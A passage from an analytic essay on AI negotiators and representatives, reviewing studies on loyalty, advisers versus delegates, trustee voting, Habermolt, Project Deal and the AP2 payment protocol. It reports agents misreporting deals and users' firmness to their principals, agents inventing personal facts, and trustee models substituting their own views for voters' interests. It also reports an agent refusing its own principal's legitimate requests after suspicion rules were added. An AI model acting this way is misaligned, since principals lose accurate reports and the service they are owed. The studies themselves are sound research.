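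The rules also made the agent harder for its own principal to work with. It refused the principal's requests in 9 of 12 runs designed to test this, apparently because it mistook her for the adversary. When each message was labeled with its reader, the number fell to 3. Instructions to be suspicious can make it harder for an agent that talks to two people with opposed interests to keep track of which one it serves.

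Li and Shi found that fewer leaks came with more refusals across the prompts and training methods they tried, and they argue that this trade-off is structural. But the fact that several methods failed, mostly on small models, doesn't prove that no method could avoid it. Li and Shi also point to a similar trade-off in a commercial model. Anthropic found that training Claude Opus 4.7 in business skills and resistance to adversarial agents had contributed to dishonesty. It dropped that training for Opus 4.8, which was more honest but easier to scam and worse at negotiating.

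PrincipalBench mainly records failures of loyalty and doesn't score the value of the final deal, so Pan and colleagues had to add payoffs when they adapted its scenarios. *Loyal Agents* (2026) criticizes research in this area more broadly for not testing how well agents protect both a principal's interests and her sensitive information under strategic pressure.

### Real people with an adviser, a coach or an autonomous agent

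The users in those tests were simulated, and real people may ignore good advice or prefer to decide for themselves. Zhu and colleagues studied 243 people who traded coloured chips in groups of three. Each colour was worth different amounts to different players, and players knew only their own values. On each turn, one player proposed a swap, such as seven red chips for three green, and the other two privately accepted or declined. If both accepted, the software picked one of them at random to make the trade.

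Each group played three games of nine turns, one each with the Advisor, the Coach and the Delegate. "Delegate" here means the AI that acts without the player's approval. Players could choose on every turn whether to use the AI, and couldn't see whether anyone else did. All three AIs ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Afterwards, 44% of players said they would choose the Advisor for another game, 19% the Delegate, 15% the Coach and 21% no AI. One player who chose the Advisor wrote, "I also like that I still have full control."

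But groups gained most when they had access to the Delegate. The researchers measured group surplus, the players' total gain as a share of the maximum possible. All-human groups in an earlier study had averaged 0.537. Access to the Delegate raised this by 0.084 (p = .033), while the Advisor added 0.006 and the Coach 0.026, neither distinguishable from no effect.

The p-value means that if the Delegate made no difference, chance would produce a difference this large about 3% of the time. But the researchers tested three forms of help, which made it more likely that at least one would show such a difference by chance. They used the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which multiplies the smallest of three p-values by three. The result is .10, above the usual threshold of .05, so the gain is suggestive but not established.

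The comparison with an earlier study adds some doubt, because the two sets of players had the same game and pay but took part at different times and may have differed in other ways. The size of the gain is also a little odd. It puts the Delegate groups at about 0.62, above the 0.595 the AI scored in simulations where it played all three seats, even though people made about half the proposals in the Delegate games.

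Zhu and colleagues attribute the Delegate's advantage to what they call a human filter in the other games, where players could weaken or ignore the AI's proposals. Advisor users changed 29% of the offers it recommended, and made them smaller more often than larger. Only about 30% of Coach users changed their offer after its comments. People tend to like modest, even swaps, such as one chip for one, which may maintain trust over a longer relationship but often miss larger gains.

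The filter can't explain most of the difference between the Delegate and the Advisor, though. Accepted trades that began with AI help were similar in number (160 in the Delegate games and 158 in the Advisor games) and in average joint gains (3.29 and 3.20). The trades that people proposed without AI differed more, with 186 in the Delegate games, worth 3.11 each, and 157 in the Advisor games, worth 2.68 each. These manual trades account for nearly nine-tenths of the Delegate's lead in total joint gains, calculated as the number of trades times their average value.

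The Delegate's bolder offers may have improved opportunities for the other players. Players who never used the Delegate for a proposal gained 21.6% more than players in the all-human study, and slightly more than the Delegate's users. But this result has a p-value of .054 before correction and .16 after. Players also chose whether to use the AI, so the better bargainers may have preferred to play without it. The Advisor games had about as many AI-assisted trades but no such benefit for non-users, which makes that explanation more likely.

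Delay may also have put the Advisor and Coach at a disadvantage. The model took over ten seconds to reply, and players had only 60 seconds for a proposal. With the Advisor or Coach, players then had to read the reply and act on it, while the Delegate acted at once. An owner with hours to answer her negotiator's questions might make much better use of an adviser.

Involved users raised payouts in Pan and colleagues' experiment, while the people who gave up control in the chip game seem to have gained most. Both results can be right. Pan and colleagues found gains mainly in contests over price, where firmness helps one side. The chip game rewards groups for finding good trades, and simulated users brought no significant gain in the games in Pan and colleagues' experiment that depended on finding them. The researchers also assigned players' goals in the chip game, so the AI never had to ask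 players what they wanted.

### Signs of anticipation in AI negotiators

During the task, a user's approval gives an AI negotiator only permission to close the deal, but training on people's ratings could still make the negotiator behave as if approval mattered more.

Some of the behaviour in the user-presence experiment fits this explanation. Agents exaggerated how firm their users were, and much of the misreporting disappeared without the consent step. The agent that blamed "the system" gave an excuse that a person might use to avoid criticism. But agents also misled passive users, who had already left the decision to them. Misreporting was no rarer when the user could read the whole conversation, though one would expect an agent seeking approval to misreport less if it knew its user could check. Confusion between two long conversations would explain many of the false reports just as well.

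Consultation also removes much of the need to forecast. An agent that asks whether to accept $43, and does what the user says, is following the kind of late instruction that Burke's argument about timing supports. It anticipates the user's response only when it decides what to ask and how to describe the choice. To test for anticipation, researchers could keep the payoffs the same and vary what the user says they will review. If agents bargained harder for a user who promised to look only at the price, and explored more alternatives for one who promised to ask about the process, they would be responding to the expected review much as people do.

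In the chip game, the Advisor recommended the trades that the model rated best, and players often passed them over or made them smaller. If it had correctly anticipated what players would approve, it would have suggested the modest, even swaps they liked. Players would probably have accepted more of its advice but gained less from it.

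## Experiments on AI representatives that use their own judgement

The Advisor in the chip game already had to use some judgement about a player's interests. Most studies of AI systems with more room for judgement concern voting and group deliberation. These studies can show what an AI system relies on when nobody has told it a person's wishes. A negotiator is in the same position when its instructions don't cover a question. The baker's negotiator, for example, had to guess how much she feared paying for flour she couldn't use. The studies can't show how independent judgement affects a price, because a voter has no deal to lose and no opponent making counteroffers.

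### Voting as a delegate or as a trustee

In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had four language models vote on American policy questions on behalf of 100 invented people. They used GPT-4o to write each person's biography, including age, job, income, religion and party. The group had 39 Democrats, 36 Republicans and 25 independents. The voting models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku, in versions their developers have since replaced.

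"Delegate" has roughly its political meaning here. In the delegate condition, the model read a person's biography and predicted whether they would vote yes or no. The biographies often mentioned political values, but nobody had told the model how to vote, so even as a delegate it had to guess the person's wishes.

In the trustee condition, the model instead scored from 0 to 100 how good it would be for the person if the policy passed, and how good if it failed. (Burke's trustee looked to the good of the nation, while this one looks only to the good of one voter.) In one version, the model gave a short-term score *S* and a long-term score *L* for each result, and the researchers combined them:

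U = αS + (1 − α)L

Here α is the weight on the short term, and the vote is yes if U is higher when the policy passes. In the other version, the model scored six successive five-year periods:

U = u<sub>0</sub> + αu<sub>1</sub> + α²u<sub>2</sub> + … + α⁵u<sub>5</sub>

In this formula a high α gives more weight to the future, the reverse of its meaning in the first.

One of the invented voters is a Republican manager who looks after her elderly parents. A Claude model scored universal healthcare for her at 55 in the short term and 70 in the long term if it passed, and 75 and 50 if it failed. With a weight of α on the short term, passing is worth 70 − 15α to her and failing is worth 50 + 25α, so the trustee votes yes when α is below 0.5. The delegate voted no, citing her party and her belief in individual responsibility.

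In a second example, the time horizon makes no difference. GPT-4o considered a state pension for a Republican woman in poor health, and scored the two time horizons 85 and 90 if it passed, and 50 and 40 if it failed. The trustee therefore votes yes whatever α is, but the delegate voted no. The vote changed because the researchers asked what would benefit her instead of what she would choose. That change in the question may affect the study's results as much as the weight on long-term interests does.

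### Expert opinion and the models' own opinions

Experts largely agree on five of the policy questions: carbon emissions, genetically modified food, free trade, fluoride in water and childhood vaccination. Another ten were contested, including abortion, immigration and the minimum wage. Fulay and colleagues also asked each model, without giving it a biography, whether it would support each policy, and called the answer the model's default.

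On the contested questions, all four models voted in line with their own defaults more often when they acted as trustees and gave most weight to the long term.

| Model | Delegate votes that match the model's default | Long-term trustee votes that match it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |

Support for more immigration, which all four models favoured by default, rose from 59% of votes to 92%. On the settled questions, trustee votes mostly moved towards the experts' views. Support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%. Claude Sonnet's agreement with the experts rose by 17 percentage points and Claude Haiku's by 4, while GPT-4o mini's fell.

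The results on settled questions can't show that the trustees judged better, even though they look like a good argument for trustees. Each settled question came in two opposite wordings, giving 40 defaults across the four models, and 39 of them matched the experts. A vote that moved towards the experts therefore almost always moved towards the model's own opinion too. To tell better judgement from a pull towards the model's own opinion, researchers would need questions on which the models' defaults are wrong.

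A move towards the default on the contested questions isn't always a bias, because a state pension or free healthcare may be good for someone with little money, whatever their politics. This would help explain why agreement with the default rose from 54% to 76% among people earning under $50,000, but only from 73% to 78% among those earning over $100,000. It is a less plausible explanation for the change on immigration.

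The results by party are more worrying. The delegate's votes matched the default 19% of the time for Republicans and 92% for Democrats, while the trustee's matched it 62% of the time for Republicans and 86% for Democrats. The gap between the parties shrank from 73 percentage points to 24, so the trustee's votes depended much less on who the voter was.

This matters to anyone who chooses a negotiator gyroscopically, for its values and judgement, because she expects it to apply that judgement to her own circumstances. It may well do so when the facts point clearly one way, but when they don't, it may rely on its own view of the matter. If the baker's negotiator falls back on a standard attitude to risk, a cautious baker and a bold one will get the same contract. In Pettit's terms, a representative whose choices hardly vary from one principal to the next indicates very little about any of them.

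GPT-4o mini also contradicted itself when proposals were worded in opposite ways. As a trustee, it voted to allow genetically modified food every time and to ban it 97% of the time. Fulay and colleagues suspect that the model wasn't capable enough to give reliable scores. A negotiator with this fault might approve of whichever offer it had just read. The larger GPT-4o was more consistent about immigration. As a trustee, it favoured an increase in 98% of votes and opposed a reduction in 93%, compared with 66% and 70% as a delegate.

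Since a model invented all the voters, nobody could say whether the delegate had predicted them correctly or the trustee had served them well.

### Testing a representative by the outcome

Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, propose a test that doesn't depend on how a representative reasons. They call a representative faithful if the group's decision is worth the same to the person, on average, as it would have been if she had taken part herself. In simplified form, if g(ω) is the value to her of an outcome ω, the test looks at the gap

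| E[g(ω) when she takes part] − E[g(ω) when the representative does] |

and takes the largest gap across the decision procedures and payoff measures under consideration. A smaller gap means better representation.

An alternative is to check whether the representative says what she would have said. Jarrett and colleagues think this is too strict, because she could have made the same point in other words, and also too lenient, because small differences in each reply can add up over several rounds.

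Jarrett and colleagues tried the idea on records of British volunteers who had discussed political questions in groups of three to five. Each volunteer wrote an opinion, an AI mediator drafted a statement the group might agree on, each volunteer wrote a critique of the draft, and the mediator revised it. The AI representative took over only the critique. The researchers fine-tuned two language models, with 1 billion and 30 billion parameters, on 5,484 critiques by 1,828 people. Although their definition is about outcomes, they trained the models only to imitate, by assigning a high probability to what each person had written. They then tested the models on 462 other people.

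The models predicted critiques best when they were given what the person had written about other questions, and demographic details helped much less. One participant supported a wealth tax but worried that a severe one would drive rich people out of the country. The larger fine-tuned model's prediction included the same point, while the smaller model's only praised the draft.

When critiques from fine-tuned models replaced the volunteers' own, the revised statements had about the same estimated value to the volunteers as before. Critiques from models without fine-tuning led to clearly lower estimates. Another model produced these estimates, and no volunteer judged the new statements. Jarrett and colleagues say that human endorsement would be a firmer test, and that they built the representatives for simulations, not to replace people in real decisions.

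They also had a larger language model compare the revised statements with the originals. By that measure, replacing one person's critique made little difference, whichever model wrote the replacement, probably because the mediator tended to disregard outlying critiques. A representative can therefore do well on an outcome test simply because it has little influence. That is less likely in a sale, where the negotiator is one of only two parties.

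The test also needs to change to suit bargaining. If the bicycle owner would have got $170 by herself and her negotiator gets $190, the outcomes aren't equivalent, but she has no complaint. She wants a negotiator that does at least as well as she would have. The test also doesn't account for authorship, since a negotiator could use terms she never considered to reach a deal worth as much as the one she would have made.

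### Correcting a representative on Habermolt

Habermolt, a public website that Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) describe in *HABERMOLT*, gives its users an AI representative that they can correct. It works as follows:

1. The agent interviews its user and keeps notes on their views in a memory.
2. At intervals the user sets, it looks through the open deliberations and joins those on which it thinks it knows the user well enough.
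3. It writes an opinion for the user, ranks the statements that agents have proposed as a common position, and may propose one itself.
4. The site picks a winner with the Schulze method, a voting rule based on comparing the statements in pairs.
5. The user can edit the memory, opinion, ranking or statement at any time, and the site then works out the winner again.

Users can also send their agent to a particular deliberation, and the agent first interviews them on the topic. Each user gets a weekly email showing an action by their agent that another model has flagged as likely to misrepresent them.

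When Low and colleagues wrote their paper, the site had 159 agents, 140 deliberations and 2,404 opinions. They compared opinions within each deliberation on a similarity scale where identical texts score 1. Opinions that agents wrote without consulting their users averaged 0.745, compared with 0.649 for opinions written after an interview on the topic. In one deliberation, 36 of the 54 opinions written without consulting users began with the same four words.

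Longer memories didn't make opinions more distinctive. Agents that users ran themselves, presumably on a wider range of models, wrote opinions that were just as alike (0.747). This resembles the trustee votes, and Low and colleagues likewise suggest that the model's own view of a topic may be replacing what the agent knows about its user. But the evidence is thin, because only 33 opinions came from topic interviews and people who sit through an interview may already have more unusual views.

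Few users corrected their agents. Of the 91 people who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted on the site, only 8 ever revised one. The rest may have been satisfied, or may never have checked. *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, a Cooperative AI Foundation article by two of Habermolt's builders, gives the second explanation, that people don't bother to check when the result won't change anything.

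Those who did ask for corrections mostly wanted the agent to soften a claim, add a missing consideration, or write more simply. The designers may be partly responsible for the requests to soften claims, because they instructed the agent to state a clear position and forbade words such as "however". One user objected that Soviet central planning had failed. The agent accepted the point in its rewrite but still concluded in favour of world government, and the user gave up.

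Habermolt's builders contrast it with digital twins, which are models of particular people that others use to predict what those people would say or do. Someone might build a twin from a person's data or a single survey, and the person then has no way to correct it if it is wrong or they change their minds. In Pettit's terms, a twin can at best be an indicative representative. Habermolt's agents can also be responsive, but only for users who come back. The Cooperative AI Foundation warns that an agent nobody corrects will end up reflecting the company that built its model.

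The owner in a bicycle sale has money at stake, so she has more reason than a Habermolt user to check what her agent says. But she can't correct it once the deal binds, whereas Habermolt's deliberations stay open indefinitely, so a user can fix an opinion weeks later. Even on Habermolt, correcting the agent's memory affects only what it writes in future, and the user has to find and change the agent's past opinions one at a time.

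The winning statements were also vague. Low and colleagues had two models rate how actionable the statements were on a scale from 1 to 5, and the averages were 2.2 and 1.5. A group can agree on a general principle and leave the details for later, but negotiators have to agree on a price before they can sign a contract.

### Dividing a budget through an agent

Anthis, Burke and colleagues ran into a similar problem in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026). When AI representatives of simulated people drafted policies on AI safety, they agreed so readily that every discussion ended at the earliest possible round. The researchers then had them divide a budget between four priorities, so more money for one meant less for another. This task is closer to bargaining than those in the other studies.

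A person's influence score measures how similar the final budget was to the one that person wanted. It is 100 minus half the sum of the absolute differences between the two budgets. If someone wanted to split the money 40, 30, 20 and 10 among four priorities, and the group gave each priority 25, the differences add up to 40 and the score is 80.

In 5,947 discussions between AI representatives of simulated people, representatives told to write longer messages or be less cooperative had more influence. So did those that asked for specific numbers, and honest numbers worked better than exaggerated ones. Among the underlying models, Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and Mistral Large the least. Two people with the same wishes could therefore have different amounts of influence, much as they could get different prices in the car-sale experiment.

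The advantage of being uncooperative seems to contradict the results of Vaccaro and colleagues' competition, in which warm agents reached more deals. A likely explanation is that the budget discussions couldn't fail, because a separate AI system wrote a final budget whatever happened. A stubborn agent therefore couldn't lose a deal by driving the others away, whereas a seller's negotiator usually can.

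Anthis and colleagues then had 746 real people try three procedures: speaking for themselves in a discussion with four AI agents, having an agent interview them and speak for them, or giving their views to a single AI system that wrote the budget alone. Most preferred to speak for themselves. On a scale where the single system scores 0 and speaking for oneself scores 100, being represented by an agent scored 68 for satisfaction and 82 for fairness. So people rated being represented by an agent above giving their views to a single system, but many still put some value on taking part themselves.

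### The dispute over political proxies

In *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (AI Frontiers, 2025), an excerpt from their book *Rewiring Democracy*, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders imagine an AI proxy that learns a citizen's political preferences and helps them vote, or eventually votes for them. The proxy consults the citizen only when their past behaviour doesn't make their position clear, and each citizen can decide how often it should check. Ballots could then be more frequent and offer more than yes or no. More speculatively, millions of proxies could debate and vote on laws together. Schneier and Sanders think this could give more influence to people whom elections leave unrepresented.

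They acknowledge that a proxy might misunderstand its owner, favour the views of the company that built it, or be hacked. They worry most that people, who form their political views by discussing and arguing, may lose the ability to do so if proxies do it for them.

Opponents of handing politics to such agents make a stronger version of this point, which would apply even to a proxy that never made a mistake. They argue that taking part in democracy is valuable in itself, not only as a way for people to get what they already want. In their view, citizens who take part show their commitment through effort, learn from the experience, and run less risk that an intermediary will dilute their aims. These opponents also value delegation, which lets governments use expertise, but they fear that a few companies will own the agents through which people do nearly everything online. The Cooperative AI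 Foundation concedes a related point, that knowing what someone would prefer is far from having a mandate to act for them.

Most of the civic argument doesn't apply to a bicycle sale, because people don't think worse of a society whose members avoid haggling. The point about learning applies in part, because an owner who never hears what buyers say will find it harder to brief her next negotiator or judge how well it did.

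Schneier and Sanders's rule for when to ask would also suit a negotiator, but it requires the AI to recognise when it has too little information. Habermolt's agents were supposed to join only deliberations on which they could speak for their users, but they still produced similar-sounding opinions. A negotiator that is wrongly confident about its principal's wishes won't ask her, and she may not find out what it assumed until she reads the contract.

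## A field trial: Anthropic's Project Deal

In Project Deal, the AI negotiators couldn't ask their principals anything, even when unsure what the principals wanted. Anthropic ran the trial in its San Francisco office for a week in December 2025 and published the results in April 2026. The principals were 69 employees who volunteered, and the goods were their own belongings. Unlike the participants in most negotiation experiments, they had real wishes and had to live with the results.

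Claude, Anthropic's AI model, first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes. It asked what they wanted to sell and for how much, what they might buy and what they would pay, and how they wanted their agent to behave. Anthropic used the answers to write a system prompt for each person's agent. Each person had a $100 budget, which they received afterwards as a gift card, minus what their agent had spent and plus what it had earned.

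The agents traded on Slack, the messaging service the company uses. Software picked agents in random order, and each could advertise an item, make an offer or close a deal. Once trading began, no human intervened or had to approve a deal. Anthropic says it doesn't think people should use such agents this way in the real world.

Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once, with the same people and belongings. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's leading model at the time. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Participants didn't know which market was real until they had seen all four sets of results and answered a survey about them.

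In the real market, every agent ran on Opus. The agents made 186 deals from more than 500 listed items, for a total of just over $4,000. Each person made about five purchases or sales on average, at an average price of about $21. The participants then met and exchanged the goods.

### The advantage of a stronger model

In the mixed markets, people closed about two more deals when Opus represented them than when Haiku did (p = .001). Opus also got higher prices, averaging $3.64 more on the 44 items that it sold in one mixed market and Haiku sold in the other. One broken folding bicycle went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

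Anthropic also compared prices for the same item across all 782 deals in the four markets, taking both sides' models into account. It estimated that Opus earned $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The average price was about $20, so each advantage was 12% or 13% of a typical item's price. That is much more than the 2% that Stanford HAI reports for buyers with weaker agents in simulated retail sales, perhaps because used goods have no standard price.

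This is good evidence of cause and effect because Anthropic assigned the models at random. Some people also had a different model in each mixed market, so Anthropic could compare the same person's results with each model, with the same belongings and instructions. However, the agents chose whom to deal with, and Anthropic notes that its price estimates may be too high if Opus was better at finding good opportunities. The two extra deals may also have come partly at the expense of people with Haiku, since a buyer who has just bought one bicycle is unlikely to want another. Giving everyone Opus therefore wouldn't necessarily lead to two more deals each.

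The evidence on Haiku also comes from deals that nobody carried out, because only Opus agents traded in the real market. This probably had little effect on prices, since each person's agents had the same instructions in all four markets. It matters more for what people said about the deals, because they never had to pay for or collect anything Haiku bought.

### Whether people noticed a weaker agent

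Participants rated the fairness of individual deals on a scale from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). The averages were 4.05 for deals by Opus and 4.06 for deals by Haiku. Participants were about 0.2 points more satisfied with Opus's deals on a seven-point scale, but chance could easily explain that difference. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked Opus's results higher and 11 ranked Haiku's higher.

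Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model didn't notice their disadvantage. The rankings are weak evidence for this, because they lean towards Opus and the group was small. At least 20 of the 28 would have had to prefer Opus for the result to be statistically significant. If 60% of users in general preferred Opus's results, a group of 28 would reach 20 only about 15% of the time. The fairness averages may also hide unfair deals, since a deal that was unfair to the buyer and one that was unfair to the seller would average out to 4.

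Anthropic's conclusion is still plausible. Losing about $2.50 on each of five deals comes to roughly $13, which is easy to overlook among purchases and sales of different things. An ordinary customer also couldn't compare four sets of results, as the participants could, so someone who got $38 for a broken bicycle would have no reason to think another agent could have got $65. This weakens removal as a safeguard in gyroscopic representation, because a principal won't replace a negotiator over a loss she doesn't know about.

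The people who preferred Haiku's results weren't necessarily mistaken. They may have cared more about which things they got than about saving a few dollars.

### Instructions to bargain hard

Participants wanted different things from their agents. One said it was important that colleagues thought of him as "nice and not a haggler", while another told his agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Anthropic had Claude read the interviews and identify the people who had asked for aggressive bargaining. The table compares the estimated effect of that request with the effect of having Opus instead of Haiku.

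| Result | Effect of having Opus | Effect of asking for aggressive bargaining |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an item sells | +6.6 percentage points (p = .057) | +5.2 percentage points (p = .43) |
| Price received as seller | +$2.68 (p = .030) | +$0.95 (p = .275), allowing for the asking price |
| Price paid as buyer | −$2.45 (p = .015) | +$0.56 (p = .778) |

Sellers who asked for aggressive bargaining got about $6 more per item, but they had set asking prices about $26 higher on average, which explains almost all of the difference.

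The agents could follow instructions about style. One participant, Rowan, asked for the manner of "an exasperated cowboy down on his luck", and the agent used it in its advertisements and while haggling. In one all-Opus market, this agent advertised for a bicycle and said it had up to $100 to spend, but paid only $65 for a folding bicycle after the seller's agent had suggested about $75.

Anthropic concludes that model quality mattered much more than instructions, but the trial was far better at detecting the effect of the model. Each person's instructions were the same in all four markets, so Anthropic could measure the effect of instructions only by comparing different people who were trading different things. The estimated effects of the model and the instructions on the chance of a sale are similar, and neither is statistically significant. For buyers, the estimated effect of asking for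 aggressive bargaining was $0.56, and the p-value implies a margin of error of nearly $4 on either side. That range includes $2.45, the saving from having Opus, so asking for aggressive bargaining could have helped buyers as much as having Opus did.

Allowing for the asking price also removes part of what the principal told the agent to do. "Ask for $40 and take no less than $30" is an instruction, and a more definite one than "bargain hard". Sellers with higher asking prices may have owned better things, so the extra $6 doesn't prove that asking for more works. But the trial provides evidence only against the value of asking for toughness on top of those figures, and little about the value of the figures themselves.

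Price is also the wrong measure for the man who didn't want to seem like a haggler. His instruction worked if his colleagues thought well of him afterwards, even if he got less for his things.

### Why prompts mattered more in the car sale

Anthropic acknowledges some tension between its result and that of the car experiment by Imas and colleagues, in which who wrote the prompt explained most of the variation in deals. Part of the explanation is that the car experiment measured the effect of the whole prompt, while Anthropic tested a single feature. Two prompts could both ask for aggressive bargaining but differ in what to offer first, when to concede and when to walk away.

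The way people gave their instructions also differed. Participants in the study by Imas and colleagues wrote and tested their own prompts, while Anthropic produced the employees' prompts from the interviews. Someone who would have forgotten to set a minimum price could still give one when the interviewer asked. This probably removed much of the difference between people who are good at writing prompts and people who aren't.

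The car experiment also gave everyone the same car and the same limits, so differences in strategy were easy to see. The office market had hundreds of different items, and each owner set their own prices. With only 69 people, the effect of bargaining style would have been hard to separate from this variation.

There was less room for tactics in the office, too. The median item sold for $12, so the seller's asking price and minimum may often have been only a few dollars apart, whereas the car agents had $4,000 to divide. Anthropic didn't make the market especially competitive, and colleagues who wanted to clear out their closets may have asked for prices they were happy to accept. Agents could also look for another buyer or seller instead of pressing the one they had. An Opus agent offered a lab-grown ruby for $60 and got $65 because several agents wanted it, and its haggling had little to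 do with the price.

Changing the model made little difference in the car sale, unlike in Project Deal. Both results make sense if the choice of model matters more when the model has to supply the strategy. The car prompts contained a strategy, so different models could follow much the same plan. The employees gave mostly prices and a tone, which left the strategy to the model, and Opus may have produced better strategies than Haiku. Neither study tests this explanation. Researchers could test it by having the same people give both a short interview and a full strategy for the same goods, then trying each with both models.

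Even if specialist negotiators make the wording of prompts matter less, differences in what principals want could still lead to very different deals, according to a talk on the work of Imas and colleagues.

### What a short interview leaves out

One participant's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. Anthropic found it uncanny how accurately the agent had judged his taste. In Pettit's terms, the agent's choice was a good indication of what he liked, but he had no obvious use for a second snowboard. He may not have thought to mention the first one in the interview, just as the baker didn't connect her lease with her flour contract.

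The agent could have avoided this mistake by asking him whether he already owned a snowboard, or he could have refused the deal if he'd had the right to. Better haggling wouldn't have helped, because he didn't need a second snowboard at any price. Following the prompt more closely would have helped only if the prompt said what he owned. The trial's statistics count the duplicate snowboard as a completed deal, and a low price would make it look like a good one.

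Other gaps were deliberate. Mikaela told her agent it could buy itself a gift for under $5, and it bought 19 ping-pong balls for $3. She didn't choose the balls, but she had decided to let the agent choose and had set the limit. The man with the snowboards hadn't decided to let his agent choose whether he should own two.

Agents also invented facts about their principals. In an exchange about a free day with an employee's dog, one agent excused its slow reply by saying it had been busy moving into a new place. Anthropic suspects the model was playing the part of a person chatting online. The employees did meet for the day with the dog, and the invention seems to have done no harm. Inventing a recent brake repair when selling a bicycle would be more serious, because the buyer might rely on the claim and the owner might be held responsible for it.

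### Capability without a choice of values

The trial supports the idea that it matters who represents a principal, but it doesn't test gyroscopic choice. Anthropic varied the models' capability but didn't set out to compare models with different values. A principal who chooses a negotiator gyroscopically might want one that is patient, or one that won't pressure a buyer who is short of money. Opus's better prices don't show whether she would be happier with a negotiator that shared those values.

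The participants didn't choose their models, either. Those who got Opus in a mixed market got better deals by luck, so they can't claim authorship of the terms for having picked the right representative. A test of gyroscopic choice would offer people several similarly skilled negotiators with different habits, and a record of how each had behaved. Researchers could give some people the negotiator they chose and others a random one, then compare how satisfied the two groups were after exchanging the goods.

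The participants in Project Deal were also unusual. They were volunteers who worked for the company that made the models, and they were probably more willing than most people to let an AI trade for them. When Anthropic asked whether they would pay for such a service, 46% said yes, but this is poor evidence of what the public would pay for. Of the 69 participants, 17 didn't finish the survey. The sums were also small, and few people would be as relaxed about an unwanted car as about an unwanted snowboard.

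### Other trials and commercial services

Anthropic later ran a trial in which employees used agents to trade books, according to Prothom Alo's *মানুষের মতো দর–কষাকষি করতে এআই এজেন্টকে প্রশিক্ষণ দিচ্ছে অ্যানথ্রপিক*, a 2026 Bengali news article that cites India Today. Agents instructed to bargain hard got slightly better deals. This may be the kind of small effect that Project Deal couldn't detect, but the article gives no figures, so it isn't clear how strong the evidence is.

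The article also reports that cooperative agents sometimes accepted books they liked less so that everyone would get something. Many principals would object to that, but an employee trading with colleagues might well want it.

Consumer services have begun to offer similar help. *When AI agents haggle, who gets stuck with the bill?*, a column in The Business Times, describes how Meta's Muse found a cheaper internet plan and asked the columnist whether it should call the provider to get the bill lowered. The columnist could decide whether the call went ahead, a choice Project Deal's participants never had. One anecdote isn't enough to tell whether such calls save money.

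The largest trial came before Project Deal. *FishBargain* (Kong, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that thousands of people tested on Xianyu, a Chinese marketplace for used goods. It bargains for sellers, who are often offline when a buyer writes. One part of the system works out what the buyer is offering, another chooses a move such as a counteroffer or a refusal, and a third writes the message. When the agent makes a counteroffer, the software draws the price at random from a range based on the buyer's latest offer and the lowest price the seller will take, rather than letting the language model choose it.

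In the published tests, the full system reached a deal in 69% of dialogues, compared with 55% for a plain language model. Keeping track of the buyer's offers was enough to raise the rate to 68%. The full system's prices were on average 15% of the way from the seller's lowest price to the asking price, compared with 5% for the plain model. For a bicycle listed at $250 with a lowest price of $170, those averages are about $182 and $174. Kong and colleagues write that a higher percentage is better for the buyer, but by their formula it is better for the seller.

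These figures come from dialogues in which another model, GPT-4o, judged whether the two sides had agreed and at what price. They don't show what the thousands of sellers earned or whether they liked their deals.

FishBargain also limits the seller's authorship. At each turn, the software picks a persuasive technique for the agent at random, such as offering a gift or free shipping, promising good after-sales service, or warning that the item could sell out soon. The seller's lowest price keeps the agent from selling too cheaply, but a random draw can still lead it to promise a buyer something the seller never decided to give.

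## What developers' published rules offer a principal

A seller on Xianyu can forbid her agent from promising free shipping only if she knows it might do so. Some companies now publish rules on how users authorise agents, whose instructions a model should follow and what values it should have. These documents show what control a company intends to give a principal, but they don't show how its models behave.

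### How AP2 records a user's authorisation

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. According to PYMNTS's *Google and Mastercard Contribute Agentic Commerce Standards to FIDO Alliance*, Google donated it on 28 April 2026 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops authentication standards. Version 0.2 came out the same day. Its main addition, according to Google's *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*, lets an agent pay while the user is absent, for example to buy tickets the moment they go on sale.

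The first version had an Intent Mandate, which AP2 defined as a record of the conditions under which an agent could buy something for an absent user. Version 0.2 divides this job between two signed records. An open Checkout Mandate limits what the agent may buy, and an open Payment Mandate limits how it may pay. "Open" means that the mandate contains conditions but doesn't yet refer to a particular purchase. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes the following steps:

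1. The user gives the agent a task. The agent drafts the open mandates and repeats back what it thinks the user wants.
2. A "trusted surface", which is a screen run by ordinary code and not by a language model, shows the user the mandates. The user approves them, perhaps with a fingerprint, and the software signs them. They include a key that ties them to this one agent.
3. The user leaves, and the agent shops. The merchant signs a checkout that lists the exact goods and price.
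4. The agent signs closed mandates for that checkout.
5. The company that holds the user's payment details checks the payment against the user's limits. The merchant checks the basket against the permitted goods and merchants.
6. The merchant and its payment processor return signed receipts, which can serve as evidence in a dispute.

The second step guards against the kind of false report that Pan and colleagues observed, in which an agent told its user that a deal included a ball when it didn't. But the agent writes the mandate that the user signs, so the mandate can still reflect a misunderstanding of the task. A user who approves the draft without reading it authorises a purchase while deciding very little about it.

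AP2 is designed on the assumption that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so it treats every language model, including the user's own agent, as a potential attacker. Its limits on the agent are meant to cap the harm if the agent chooses badly, not to make it choose well. This is a very pure form of the mandate model, since it requires almost no trust in the representative's judgement or motives.

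The design also partly hides the user's highest price from the merchant. That figure is in the Payment Mandate, which goes to the payment companies, while the merchant receives the Checkout Mandate. By the time anyone checks the limit, the merchant has already signed the price. But AP2 allows one company to play several roles, so a large retailer that processes its own payments could learn how much a customer was willing to spend and use this the next time she shops there.

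### What the signed limits leave open

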